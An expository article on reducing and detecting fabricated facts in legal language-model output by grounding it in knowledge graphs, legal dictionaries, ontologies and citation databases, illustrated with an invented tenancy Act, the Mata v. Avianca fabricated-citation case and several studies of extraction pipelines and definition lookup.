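# Grounding Language Models in Legal Knowledge Graphs, Dictionaries and Ontologies

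## Foreign facts, grounding and the kinds of legal reference source

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, draft legal briefs, summarise judgments and answer questions about the law. Sometimes they add a case, statutory provision, date or party that no source contains. Structured legal sources, such as dictionaries of legal terms and databases of provisions and decisions, can help prevent these additions or catch them afterwards. Grounding means tying a model's output to an identified external source that someone can check.

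In an invented example, section 12 of a tenancy Act requires a landlord to give 30 days' notice before ending a tenancy. An amendment in force from 1 July 2025 raises this to 60 days. A tenant asks a model about a notice that the landlord gave on 10 August 2025. The model's answer is "30 days", with citations to section 12 and to a supporting case that does not exist.

The answer contains two errors, and each needs a different source to correct it. Thirty days was the law until the end of June 2025 and section 12 is a real provision, so a reader who checks an old copy of the Act will find the answer confirmed. A list of real decisions would expose the fabricated case, but correcting the notice period requires a current copy of the Act. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) separates the two errors in a taxonomy of 27 types, where "source fabrication" covers a statute or case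 that does not exist and "period error" covers a wrong deadline or limit. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) lists outdated law as a "temporal shift", to which the right response is to apply the rule in force on the date under analysis, which may not be today's date. If the landlord had given notice on 10 June 2025, 30 days would have been correct even for a tenant asking a year later, unless the amendment provided otherwise.

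### Invented cases in court

The made-up case resembles a well-known real one. In March 2023, lawyers for Roberto Mata, who was suing the airline Avianca over a knee injury, cited decisions that ChatGPT had fabricated in a filing to the federal court in Manhattan. Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of them. The judge ordered Mata's lawyers to provide copies, and they submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had also written.

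Judge P. Kevin Castel's June 2023 sanctions opinion in *Mata v. Avianca* shows how closely the fake decisions resembled real ones. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, listed a panel of real judges. Its docket number and its reference to the Federal Reporter, the printed series of US appeals decisions, were real but belonged to other cases. *Varghese* also cited further decisions. Some were invented, some had a real case name but the wrong reference, and others were real and correctly cited but did not support the point. A program that checked only whether some decision appears at the cited page would have accepted *Varghese*.

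Castel listed the harms: the opponent wastes time and money, the court loses time, the client may be deprived of arguments based on real precedents, and the judges whose names appear on bogus opinions are harmed. The penalty was $5,000 plus letters to the client and those judges, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, the researcher Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions involving AI-fabricated material.

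That database held 2,334 cases when Robert (2026) reported on it in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* on 23 November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). With a few exceptions, Charlotin counts a case only if a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, so the database leaves out hallucinations that courts missed. The quarterly count fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters of 2026, with 117 so far in the unfinished fourth quarter. Charlotin told Robert that better models and tools account for most of the decline, and that the cases are few, all things considered. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) also says that models have improved greatly since 2024, but cites hallucinations in filings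 by prominent law firms as late as April 2026 as evidence that the problem is far from solved. The count is also a poor measure of errors like the tenancy Act's outdated 30 days, because the provision is real and a court might well treat the mistake as ordinary bad research.

### What counts as a foreign fact

A foreign fact is a name, date, provision, case or claim in a model's output that appears in neither the supplied documents nor the permitted reference source. The supplied documents are those the user or the system gives the model, such as a lease or a judgment to summarise. The permitted reference source is a collection the system's designer has named in advance, such as the official text of an Act.

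The invented case is foreign to any accurate collection. Whether "30 days" is foreign depends on the permitted source. If the source holds only the current text of section 12, "30 days" does not appear in it and is foreign. If the source also keeps the old version, "30 days" is not foreign, but it is still the wrong answer for August. Screening out foreign facts is therefore not enough. Warrant is the stricter requirement. A legal claim has warrant when an authority supports it and that authority exists, applies, is current and has the stated status (binding or merely persuasive, for example).

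Researchers mostly use the broader word "hallucination", but they disagree about its scope. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) sort hallucinations by what the output is inconsistent with. A closed-domain hallucination is unfaithful to the prompt, as when a model mischaracterises an opinion it was asked to summarise. An open-domain hallucination arises when a model answers an open question about the law at large. Its output may not follow from the training corpus, which a lawyer looking for a new analogy might welcome, or it may contradict the facts of the world, which in law means misstating the law. Dahl and colleagues measured only this last form, which they think lawyers cannot tolerate.

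Fidelity to the prompt can conflict with fidelity to the law. Suppose the tenant pastes in a 2024 printout of the Act with the question. A model that follows the printout answers "30 days" and misstates the law. The correct answer, "60 days", contradicts the printout. Dahl and colleagues argue that no single setting suits everybody. A person without a lawyer, they say, may be safer with a model that questions the prompt, whereas a sophisticated lawyer may prefer one that follows it.

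A closed-domain check uses the document itself as the standard, while an open-domain check needs a settled statement of the law. *The Ground Truth about Legal Hallucinations* argues that many legal tasks have no single accepted answer to compare with. The notice period is easy to check because it is a number in a statute, but courts may differ on whether a text message counts as notice. Structured sources are much stronger on names, dates and provisions than on contested interpretations of them.

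Even when the document is the agreed standard, a claim that contradicts it is different from one that adds to it. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) introduces PARCEL, a test of 3,396 short claims about recent decisions of New York's highest court, each labelled Supported, Refuted or Not Found. Suppose a landlord's letter gives 30 days' notice. If a summary of the letter gives the period as 45 days, that claim is Refuted. If the summary adds that the letter went by registered post, and nothing in the letter supports or contradicts this, that claim is Not Found. The best models reached an accuracy of 0.97, but across models missing support was harder to detect than contradiction, and plausible invented citations caused the largest drop in performance. One likely reason missing support is harder to detect is that a single sentence can reveal a contradiction, whereas confirming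 that support is missing requires searching the whole document. Most foreign facts are unsupported additions rather than contradictions, so they belong to the harder category.

### When an addition is true

Suppose a model summarises the landlord's letter and adds that a periodic tenancy renews from one rent period to the next until somebody ends it. The definition is correct, and any legal dictionary would have something close to it, but it is not in the letter.

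Researchers working on automatic summaries met this difficulty early. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, separated intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material from the document, from extrinsic ones, which add material that a reader could not infer from it. Either kind can be true, in which case they call it a factual hallucination. In one of their examples, a model correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, although the article never mentioned the year. Annotators who read summaries of 500 BBC articles found that more than 90% of the extrinsic additions were wrong. Those systems and that rate are long out of date, but researchers still disagree about whether a summary may contain true outside facts. Maynez and colleagues reported no consensus and favoured allowing them. *FaithBench* (2024) applies the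 stricter rule, so the true statement "water is odorless" counts as a hallucination if the passage says that water has a smell.

Both rules have uses in law. A summary of a witness statement should contain nothing that the witness left out, but a plain-language explanation of a landlord's letter is of little use if it cannot explain the terms. A system's designer therefore has to state which sources it permits: the letter alone, the letter plus the definitions in the Act, or the letter plus a named dictionary. The sentence about periodic tenancies is foreign under the first policy but acceptable under the last.

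A designer can also allow additions if they are labelled. *ELLA* (2024), a system for Chinese legal advice, first has the model write an answer, then looks for the legal article behind each sentence. The article appears in a box when the user hovers over the sentence. The system explains technical terms in the same way, using China's official "judicial interpretations". If it finds neither an article nor an interpretation, no box appears, so users can at least see which sentences lack a source.

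### Dictionaries, ontologies and graphs

Four kinds of reference source recur in this field. The entries below are as invented as the Act.

| Source | What it holds | An entry for section 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal dictionary | Legal terms with their meanings, including the definitions that statutes give for their own terms | "Notice period: the number of days between service of a notice and the end of the tenancy (section 2 of the Act)" |
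| Ontology | The kinds of things in a domain, the relations allowed between them and the constraints they obey | "A provision may impose a duty on a role. Landlord is a role. A notice duty has exactly one length on any given date" |
| Knowledge graph | Particular things (nodes) and the labelled relations between them (edges) | "Section 12, version 2 → requires notice of → 60 days"; "Section 12, version 2 → in force from → 1 July 2025" |
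| Citation graph | A knowledge graph whose edges record which decision or provision cites which | "A 2023 appeal decision → cites → section 12, version 1" |

An ontology describes a domain in general and need not mention any particular statute. In *Computational Law*, Küçük and Can (2025) survey several decades of legal ontologies. LKIF Core, a widely reused example, represents basic legal concepts related to norms, actions, agents, time and place. PrOnto covers the European Union's data protection regulation and includes obligation, prohibition, violation and compliance among its concepts. Ontologies and dictionaries overlap in practice. JurWordNet is a lexical database of legal concepts organised by an ontology, and the European Legal Taxonomy Syllabus, which covers consumer law, links a set of concepts to a multilingual database of terms.

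For the tenancy answer, the dictionary only defines "notice period", a term whose meaning was not in doubt. Both "30 days" and "60 days" fit the ontology because both are lengths of time, though a check against the ontology would flag a graph that gave both for 10 August. The figure has to come from the knowledge graph, which must store point-in-time versions, meaning the text of a provision as it stood on a given date. Many publishers offer only a consolidated text, which incorporates all amendments up to a certain date and, taken alone, doesn't show how the statute read earlier.

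The citation graph is the most useful source for detecting the invented case, because the case has no node in it. The strength of this evidence depends on coverage, the share of real provisions or decisions that a source contains. A missing node is close to proof of fabrication if the graph contains every decision of the relevant courts, but if it contains only half of them, the case may be real and missing from the graph.

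### How a model writes, and where a source can intervene

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. It assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far, selects one, appends it and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how often it selects a token other than the most likely one. At temperature zero it should always select the most likely token, but the output can still be false. Dahl and colleagues ran most of their tests at temperature zero and found that hallucinations were common.

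Both tenancy errors follow from this process. If most of the model's training text about section 12 predates July 2025, "30" can easily be more likely than "60" after the words "the landlord must give". Case citations have a rigid form (two parties, a volume, a reporter, a page, a year), and a model that has learned the form can fill it with probable pieces, because the basic process doesn't include looking the case up. Models seem to hallucinate statutes less often than case law. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), annotators marked 66.9% of mentions of precedents as hallucinated, compared with 14.8% of mentions of laws.

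Designers can bring in a reference source before, during or after the model writes. The most common method, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), fetches passages from a collection and places them in the prompt before the model writes. With the amended section 12 in the prompt, "60" becomes the likely continuation, and an open-domain question becomes largely a closed-domain one. Graph retrieval is RAG that uses the edges of a knowledge graph to choose or extend the passages, so a search that finds the old section 12 can follow an edge to the amendment. A system can also put dictionary definitions in the prompt, or let the model query a database as it writes. Hicks describes a connector that lets a model query CourtListener, a collection of court decisions run by the US non-profit Free Law Project, which also offers the connector.

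RAG can still produce errors, because the search may fetch the outdated version or the model may stray from the text it received. *Gaps or Hallucinations?* (2024) relays two separate tests for legal answers produced with RAG. Correctness is whether the facts are right and relevant to the question, and groundedness is whether the answer makes valid references to relevant legal documents. An answer of "30 days" that accurately cites the old section 12 can look well grounded and still be incorrect. A 2025 study cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found that commercial research tools using RAG still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

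A program can intervene during writing by restricting which tokens the model can choose. When a citation begins, the program can block every continuation that does not match an entry on a list of real decisions. This prevents the model from citing an invented case, but the model can still cite a real one that is irrelevant.

After the model writes an answer, a program can extract each citation and look it up, or compare each claim with the source text. Free Law Project's lookup service matches citations against more than 18 million in CourtListener and flags those it cannot find. Hicks notes that the lookup establishes that a case exists, but someone must still read the case carefully to find out whether it supports the point. To learn whether a later court has overturned the case, a lawyer needs a citator, a database that records how later decisions have treated earlier ones. In the tenancy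 answer, the lookup would flag the case but miss "30 days", which only a comparison with the dated text of section 12 would catch. Once a problem is flagged, the system can delete the citation, have the model try again, or abstain, which means declining to answer or to cite when its sources do not support an answer.

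## How legal texts become a knowledge graph

To correct the tenancy answer, a knowledge graph has to record that section 12 has required 60 days' notice since 1 July 2025. Legislatures publish laws as text, so somebody has to turn that text into nodes and edges. Most projects collect the official texts, split them into provisions, give each provision an identifier, extract the things and relations it mentions, map these to an ontology, merge duplicates and validate the result.

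### Collecting, splitting and naming provisions

A legal knowledge graph can have gaps from the start because some source documents are hard to collect. Kane, Allaya and colleagues (2025), in *An Senegalese Legal Texts Structuration Using LLM-augmented Knowledge Graph*, gathered twenty Senegalese legal documents, but many recent ones existed only as scans and court judgments were hard to obtain. Slovakia lets anyone download its court decisions in bulk, but Bendová, Knap and colleagues (2025), in *What Are the Facts?*, could not match about one in ten of the 126,795 criminal verdicts in official records for 2018 to 2022 to a published decision. For one district court, they matched only 12%. They found the gap by checking against a separate official list, which many graph builders don't have.

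Next, a program splits each text. It makes sense to split statutes by their parts, chapters and sections, because lawyers cite by that hierarchy. The program that Kane and colleagues wrote reads a document from top to bottom. At each heading, it updates its record of the current position. At the start of each new article, it stores the previous one with its position, its law and the date of signature. Numbering needs care because "article 5 bis" is a separate article from article 5, and a prefix of L or R shows whether an article is legislative or regulatory.

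If the publisher uses Akoma Ntoso, most of this work is already done. Akoma Ntoso is a set of XML tags, or machine-readable labels, for legislation, parliamentary debates and judgments. One tag shows where section 12 begins and ends, and others mark its number and heading. The format began in a United Nations project for African parliaments, and the standards body OASIS later adopted it (OASIS, 2018). Italy publishes its laws in this format. *Leveraging Knowledge Graphs and LLMs to Support and Monitor Legislative Systems* (Colombo, 2024) describes a graph of Italian law with nodes and edges taken from the tags, and argues that the same method would produce comparable graphs for other countries that use the standard.

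A graph also needs one fixed name for each thing, because "section 12 of the Tenancy Act", "s 12" and "the notice section" all refer to the same provision. The European Legislation Identifier (ELI) gives each Act a permanent web address. For EU legislation, the address pattern consists of the document type, year and number (EUR-Lex, *EU Publications Office*). ELI also has a metadata ontology that covers dates and links between Acts. EUR-Lex's *Publication of ELI ontology version 1.1* (2016) defines "amends" as substantially changing another Act and "repeals" as cancelling or replacing it entirely. If the Tenancy Act's publisher supplies this metadata, the edge from the amending Act to the Tenancy Act comes from an official source and nobody has to extract it.

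Court decisions have a related scheme, the European Case Law Identifier (ECLI). *Automated Creation of the Legal Knowledge Graph* (d'Amato, Rubini and colleagues, 2025) gives the example ECLI:CE:ECHR:2022:0210JUD007397516. It identifies the European Court of Human Rights judgment of 10 February 2022 in application 73975/16.

### Turning sentences into edges

Suppose the amended section 12 reads: "A landlord must give at least 60 days' notice before ending a tenancy." Akoma Ntoso shows where this sentence stands and ELI shows which Act it belongs to, but neither records who owes what to whom, which requires an ontology of legal concepts. In the terms of LKIF Core, the landlord is an agent, giving notice is an action and the requirement is a norm. LKIF Core dates from 2007 and was published alongside a format for moving legal knowledge between systems that represent it differently. Later projects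 have built on it. For example, Küçük and Can mention JudO, an ontology of judicial decisions whose core follows LKIF Core.

Extraction produces triples, each consisting of a node, a relation and a second node. For section 12, the main ones might look like this:

| Node | Relation | Node | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenancy Act | has part | Section 12 | Akoma Ntoso tags |
| Section 12 | has version | Version 1, version 2 | Publisher's dated texts |
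| Amendment Act 2025 | amends | Tenancy Act | ELI metadata |
| Version 2 | in force from | 1 July 2025 | Commencement clause of the Amendment Act |
| Version 2 | imposes | Notice duty B | Sentence in section 12 |
| Notice duty B | falls on | Landlord | Sentence in section 12 |
| Notice duty B | has minimum length | 60 days | Sentence in section 12 |

Version 1 has a similar set of edges, with a notice period of 30 days. Giving each version its own node is the simplest arrangement, though real amendments often need a more complex one. Only the last three rows require interpreting a sentence. Splitting the duty into several edges lets a user search for every duty that falls on landlords, which a single edge reading "requires notice of 60 days" would not allow.

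Different texts use different words for the same thing, so the builder then merges duplicates. In *LLM-Assisted Ontology Engineering and Construction of a French Legal Knowledge Graph*, Montenegro, Billami and colleagues (2026) converted each label into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They merged labels of the same class when the similarity between their embeddings exceeded 0.7, out of a maximum of 1, and kept the most frequent label. In one version of their graph, this cut the number of entities from 74,035 to 20,827. They sensibly exempted numbers and legal references, because "30 days" and "60 days" may have nearly identical embeddings. Merging can also wrongly combine terms such as "landlord" and "letting agent", which are close in meaning but may carry different legal duties.

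### Patterns and language models compared

Builders have two main ways to extract triples. One is to write patterns by hand, usually as regular expressions, which specify the text to match. A pattern such as "at least [number] days' notice" finds the figure in section 12 but misses "not less than two months' notice". The other is to ask a language model to read the provision and list the relations in it.

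Bendová and colleagues tested both on 400 Slovak criminal verdicts, extracting the passage that describes what the offender did. They counted a result as correct if it matched the human annotation to within 5% of the characters. Simple patterns, which looked for fixed phrases such as "is found guilty that", succeeded in 34.5% of verdicts. They often failed because Slovak courts space out the letters of these phrases and file conversion adds stray spaces and line breaks. Patterns that allowed for this reached 89.5%. The model, Gemini Flash 2.0, reached 91.75%, and using the model only where the patterns found nothing gave 92%. Careful patterns nearly matched the model because the verdicts follow a fixed layout, and the gap is probably wider on less regular text. *PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya, 2026) reports that older pattern-based systems reached about 77% accuracy on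 privacy policies and struggled with varied sentence structure.

Patterns cost almost nothing to run, but somebody has to write them, and a new type of document may need a new set. Models adapt more easily and have become cheap. The Slovak extraction cost about $0.49 per 1,000 judgments. *From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, 2026) processed 328,605 Italian tax judgments with DeepSeek V3 and a slightly newer version of it for about $1,150, and put the price of top models at up to twenty times as much. A better model may not be worth the extra money. *SG-LegalCite* (2026) compared models on 25 Singapore judgments annotated by legal experts. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 91.3% at $0.24 a case, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 86.7% at $0.02. These scores measure how closely the output resembled the experts' text, not what share of the extracted principles was correct.

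The two methods also fail differently. When a pattern fails, it usually finds nothing or captures too much or too little of the source text. A model can produce something plausible that the source does not contain. Bendová and colleagues saw a model alter special characters and rare legal terms. Piccioli and colleagues found that a model can also give different results on the same input, even with the temperature at zero and a fixed random seed.

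Kaewsawee and colleagues describe another common error, in which models invent names for relations. If one provision yields "requires notice of" and the next yields "must notify within", a search for the first will miss the second. When they restricted the model to a fixed list, exact matches with the target vocabulary rose from 1 to 11 on a set of 15 data protection rules.

Kaewsawee and colleagues also tested their system on 200 clauses from leases, which are close to the tenancy example. The system had to label each clause as an obligation, a permission or a prohibition. Its average F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed items and false alarms, fell from 0.81 on university policies to 0.37 on the leases, and was only 0.038 for permissions. They blame the wording, because leases grant permissions with "shall be entitled", while "shall" normally signals an obligation. In a tenancy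 graph, this error would record a tenant's rights as duties.

d'Amato and colleagues used both methods on rulings of the European Court of Human Rights about violence against women. Their structured method read the details that the court's website lists for each case and produced 10,325 triples from 73 rulings. The second method had older models, GPT-4 and Mixtral, build an ontology and graphs from the text of five rulings. The team then put 13 questions to each of the five graphs, and 40 of the 65 answers agreed with the ruling. For the amount of damages and costs awarded, none of the five did. When experts first picked out the relevant passages, four of the five answers on damages and costs were right, although the total fell slightly, to 37. The team did not put the same questions to both kinds of graph, so the study doesn't show how much more accurate the structured method was. It does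 suggest that a model can miss a specific figure in a long judgment, and a specific figure is exactly what the tenancy question needs.

### The French and Senegalese graphs

Montenegro and colleagues built their French graph from 6,370 articles of law on industrial maintenance, taken from Légifrance, the official French legal website. They first had models extract relations freely from a sample of 1,389 articles. They merged similar labels, then had the models propose a vocabulary of relations to add to an existing legal ontology. With this vocabulary in the prompt, they then used the models to extract relations from all the articles. They did this once with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and once with Mistral's large model, which gave graphs of about 1.3 million and 1.1 million triples. The first graph contains 51,657 extracted relations and the second 75,870. There are far more triples than relations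 partly because the graphs use several triples to describe each relation and also store titles, dates and source passages.

After merging, 85% of relations in the GPT-4.1 graph and 96% in the Mistral graph used a relation name from the ontology. Fewer (61% and 73%) also connected the types of things that the ontology specifies for that relation; "has time", for instance, should point to a time. The prompt listed the permitted combinations, but nothing forced the models to follow them. Many of the other combinations may be reasonable uses that the ontology does not cover. When the team examined suspicious cases, they traced most of the true errors to things that the model had put in the wrong class, such as a legal source labelled as an artefact.

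All these percentages measure conformity to the ontology. The team had no set of correct answers, so none of the percentages measures how many relations state French law correctly. Merging labels raised the Mistral graph's score for permitted combinations from 50% to 73%, though no one checked the relations against their articles. A graph that gave 30 days for section 12 would score the same as one that gave 60.

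The Senegalese project extracted 7,967 articles, but its graph covers only the law on land and public property. Kane and colleagues built the graph with regular expressions, and it has 2,872 nodes and 10,774 relationships. The nodes are mainly laws, decrees, articles and the people who signed them. The relationships record, for example, that one law modifies or repeals another. Kane and colleagues call the result precise and dependable, and the work laborious, but they give no error rate.

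They tested language models separately, on 24 articles for which they had correct triples. GPT-4o scored best, with 86 out of 100, followed by GPT-4 and Mistral-Large with about 83 each. Newer models have since replaced all three. The score, ROUGE, counts the words that the model's output shares with the correct answer, so it is a poor measure of legal accuracy. If the correct answer were "Section 12 requires notice of 60 days", an output that said "30 days" instead would still share six of the seven words and score about 86.

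One article cites two ranges of provisions in a law, articles 10 to 20 and articles 24 to 37. GPT-3.5-Turbo listed only articles 10, 20, 24 and 37, omitting the rest of each range. GPT-4o recorded both ranges but left out the triples identifying which law "this law" refers to. On a different article, Pixtral-Large added a reference to a law that appeared only in the background data supplied with the article, not in its text. If that reference entered the graph, it would be a foreign fact that a later check would treat as part of the permitted source.

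### When a model builds the source that corrects models

It seems circular to let a language model build the database meant to catch language models' mistakes. If the model misreads section 12 and stores 30 days, later checks against the database will confirm the wrong answer, and users may trust it more because it matches.

Two points weaken the objection. Models usually do better with the text in front of them than from memory, so a graph extracted by a model may well be more reliable than the same model's unaided answers. A builder can also take the structure, dates and amendments from official tags and metadata, leaving the model only the edges that need interpretation. But errors still remain. In a sample of 50 Italian tax judgments, Piccioli and colleagues found that 31 of the 264 legal references their model had extracted (11.7%) were hallucinated. Most of these were supposed legal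 principles, some of which were phrases that appeared in the judgment but were not recognised principles.

One response is to have people review the model's output. Two experts with doctorates in tax law checked those 50 judgments, and on the 20 that both read, they agreed almost completely about which references mattered (an F1 of 0.97). The model's agreement with them was about 0.74. Such a review gives a trustworthy estimate of the error rate, but it covered about one judgment in 6,600, and mistakes in the others stay in the database. Checking every edge would remove much of the saving that made the model attractive. The experts' work had a wider effect when they drew up a list of 182 recognised legal principles, because a program could apply the list to every judgment.

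Builders can also attach a source to every edge. *Automatically Building and Updating a Knowledge Graph of MLIP Models* (Beer, Klochko and d'Aquin, 2026) does this for a graph about machine learning in materials science. Each triple carries a quotation or a reference to the supporting passage, so a reader can spot-check it. A language model supplies this evidence too and could invent it, so the link is of little use unless a program confirms that the quoted words appear in the document.

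Piccioli and colleagues tested such a check on legal references. Their program first looks for the exact wording in the judgment. If that fails, it converts the reference to a standard identifier and compares it with the identifiers of all the references in the judgment. If that also fails, it looks for the document's number near the year. A supposed principle must appear both in the judgment and on the experts' list. The program removed 29 of the 31 hallucinated references, which cut the rate from 11.7% to 0.9%, and wrongly removed 7 of the 233 valid ones. The two hallucinated references it missed named the wrong court, but their number and year appeared in the judgment. Bendová and colleagues replaced the model's output with the matching passage from the verdict, so altered wording could not enter their data.

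This is the best-tested reply, but it establishes only that something appears in the source. An edge wrongly saying that the tenant must give 60 days' notice would pass the filter, because "tenant" could easily appear near "60 days" in the Act. In the Italian study, experts judged about 80% of the model's explanations of why a judge had cited something to be faithful to the judgment, and the filter cannot find the other 20%.

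A third reply is to check the graph against formal constraints. The usual tool is SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language, a World Wide Web Consortium standard. A SHACL "shape" specifies what each member of a class must have. For the tenancy graph, a shape could require every notice duty to fall on at least one role and to have exactly one length, in days. The check would flag a duty with no length, or one with both 30 and 60 days, but it would accept a duty with a single incorrect length.

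Beer and colleagues use SHACL in a repair loop. When the check finds a violation, a second model corrects the graph using the violation report and the original documents, and the cycle repeats until no violations remain. In one case, the graph omitted which dataset a system had been trained on, and the repair model added it. Beer and colleagues warn that a graph can pass the check and still be incomplete or incorrect. The Italian study supports this for legal texts. Its pipeline used a different kind of schema check and reran any output that broke the required format, but the 11.7% of hallucinated references were in output that had passed.

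Constraints can even make a graph less accurate. If a shape requires a length for every notice duty and an Act requires only "reasonable notice", a model can satisfy the shape by inventing a number. Piccioli and colleagues kept their format loose partly because a rigid one might force the model to supply elements that are not in the judgment. The effect of SHACL repair on the accuracy of legal graphs is still largely untested, and Montenegro and colleagues leave it to future work.

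Somebody also has to write the constraints, which takes both legal and technical expertise, as *NL2SHACL-Bench* (2026) points out. Models can help, but this is circular again, because the constraints used to check a model's output then come from a model too. Kaewsawee and colleagues' system generated shapes from university policies with an F1 of 0.87 on a test set of 69. Ontologies raise the same problem. *OntoURL* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 open models, now dated, and found them good at understanding existing ontologies but weak at reasoning over them and building new ones. The baseline system in *Towards Automated Ontology Generation from Unstructured Text* (Talukder, Mridul and Seneviratne, 2026) had a model write an ontology from life insurance contracts, then automatically repaired errors of syntax and logic. It never checked the ontology against the contract, so if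 the first draft had left out a concept such as premium payments, the finished ontology would still pass every check.

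## Giving the model definitions from dictionaries and ontologies

A model can misread section 12 even with the current text in its prompt, because Acts often give ordinary words special meanings. One remedy is to look up the legal terms in a dictionary or ontology and add their definitions to the prompt.

### From the question to the prompt

Consider a variation on the tenancy example. The woman who wants the tenant out does not own the flat. She rents it herself and sublets a room to the tenant, and on 10 August 2025 she phoned to tell the tenant to leave. Section 2 of the Act defines both of the terms that matter here:

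| Term | General dictionary | Section 2 of the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | The owner of a property who lets it to somebody else | Anyone entitled to receive rent for the premises, including a tenant who sublets |
| Notice | A warning that something is going to happen | A written statement of the date on which the tenancy will end |

If the words have their general meanings, she is not a landlord, so section 12 does not bind her, and her call counted as notice. Under the Act's definitions, she is a landlord and her call did not count as notice, so the 60 days have not started.

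The program first finds the legal terms in the question and in section 12. Matching the text against the dictionary's entries finds "landlord" but misses "the woman I rent from", which a language model would probably catch. The program then chooses a sense for each term. "Notice" could mean a notice ending a tenancy, a notice of a rent increase or, in property law, knowledge of somebody else's rights. The question concerns ending a tenancy under this Act, so the program uses the definition in section 2. It uses a general legal dictionary only for terms the Act does not define.

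Next, the program fetches the definition and, if it has an ontology, the term's place in the hierarchy. An ontology that lists "notice ending a tenancy" and "notice of rent increase" as separate kinds of notice should discourage the model from applying the 60 days to a rent increase. Finally, the program puts the definitions in the prompt with section 12. It instructs the model to use only those definitions and to report any that are missing.

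In *TransLaw*, Xuan and Kit (2025) built a similar system to translate judgments of Hong Kong's highest court from English into Chinese. One component identifies the legal terms in each sentence, retrieves candidate translations from the Department of Justice's official glossaries and chooses one that fits the context. A second component writes the translation, and a third checks its terms against the same glossaries.

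How well the instruction works depends on the model. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) tested models on 1,244 questions in which the prompt gives a word a new meaning. GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning in 99.8% of them and GPT-5.6 Terra in 95.0%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in only 63.0%.

### Finding the definition that applies

Choosing the right definition of a term is hard in a large body of law. Title 7 of the United States Code, which covers agriculture, contains more than 1,800 definitions, according to *Transformer-Based Extraction of Statutory Definitions from the U.S. Code* (Hosabettu and Shah, 2025). Many appear far from the provisions that use them, and the same term can have several definitions. A phrase such as "as used in this section" or "for purposes of sections 427 to 427j" sets a definition's scope, which is the part of the law where it applies.

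Hosabettu and Shah trained a small language model to find these definitions, join those that run over several paragraphs, and record each term with its scope. Where the text states no scope, their program infers one from the definition's position in the Code. The model found 98.9% of the paragraphs containing definitions, and 96.8% of the paragraphs it picked out did contain one. Hand-written patterns were slightly more precise but found only 68.4%. These figures don't measure whether the program recorded the right scope. Hosabettu and Shah list amendments, effective dates and scopes that refer to distant sections among the problems still unsolved. If the amendment of 1 July 2025 had also changed the meaning of "landlord", a dictionary built this way could supply the old definition for a notice given in August.

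The program can also retrieve a definition from the wrong Act. A property tax Act might define "landlord" as the registered owner, because the owner pays the tax. Given that definition, the model will conclude that the woman who sublets is not a landlord. The instruction to use no other definitions then does harm, because following it means disregarding anything the model knows about the right definition.

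Definitions from another jurisdiction can also mislead a model. US states run their own unemployment insurance schemes alongside a federal Act, and *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025) includes a table showing whether each state's definitions differ from the federal ones. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) uses the same area of law to test research tools, partly because the states deal with similar concepts through different definitions and exceptions. A definition from another state may look plausible, so a reader is unlikely to notice the mistake. Storing the jurisdiction, Act, scope and dates with each definition lets a program reject the ones that do not apply.

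Pairing words across languages can also give the model the wrong definition. The French word "notice" usually means a leaflet or a set of instructions. A landlord's notice to leave is a "congé", and the notice period is a "préavis". A program could match the English "notice" to the French "notice", or confuse "congé" with "préavis".

The European Legal Taxonomy Syllabus, the consumer law resource that Küçük and Can describe, addresses this by keeping legal concepts separate from the words that express them. In a tenancy version, the notice document and the notice period would be two concepts. The English word "notice" could be linked to both, while the French "congé" would be linked only to the document and "préavis" only to the period. The program would still have to identify which concept "notice" refers to in a given sentence, but it would no longer treat words as having the same meaning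 just because they look alike. A person also has to make the legal judgment of whether concepts from two legal systems are close enough to link.

Even a correct dictionary helps only where it has an entry. *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu* (2026) translates Portuguese legal texts into Nheengatu, an Amazonian language, and the glossary had relevant entries for only 110 of 233 segments.

### What a definition can and cannot correct

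Definitions are best at preventing misused terms and confused categories. In the sublet flat example, they correct the model's errors about who counts as a landlord and whether a phone call is notice. They may still leave narrower questions open. If the woman had sent a text message, the definition would establish that notice must be written, but not whether a text message counts as writing.

Definitions would not correct either error in the original tenancy answer. The Act's definition of a notice period fits 30 days as well as 60, and a dictionary doesn't list court decisions, so it can't show that the cited case was invented. Telling the model to use only the supplied definitions limits the meanings it can give to words, but not the authorities it can cite.

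Statutory text has a similar limit. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* found that models hallucinated less often when given the text of the law. But a statute does not list the precedents that interpret it, so providing its text does little to keep models from inventing precedents.

### How much definitions help

Wu and Xiao ran the closest thing to a controlled test on legal documents, giving models the same multiple-choice questions with and without the relevant definition. One question was about a distribution contract that requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the "Trademarks", which the contract defines as the names in an exhibit. The models had to decide whether the distributor must report a confusingly similar name that is not in the exhibit. GPT-5.6 Terra answered wrongly without the definition and correctly with it.

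On 1,500 contract questions, definitions raised GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy from 78.7% to 84.0%. They corrected 163 of its 320 errors but made 83 correct answers wrong. Some definitions depend on other parts of the contract, and the answer to one question was in a redacted exhibit. Some questions were also defective. A model had drafted the answer key, and when two other models checked 20 of the contract questions against the sources, both agreed with the key on only 13. The gain is therefore real, but its size is uncertain, and the sample deliberately included a large share of hard questions.

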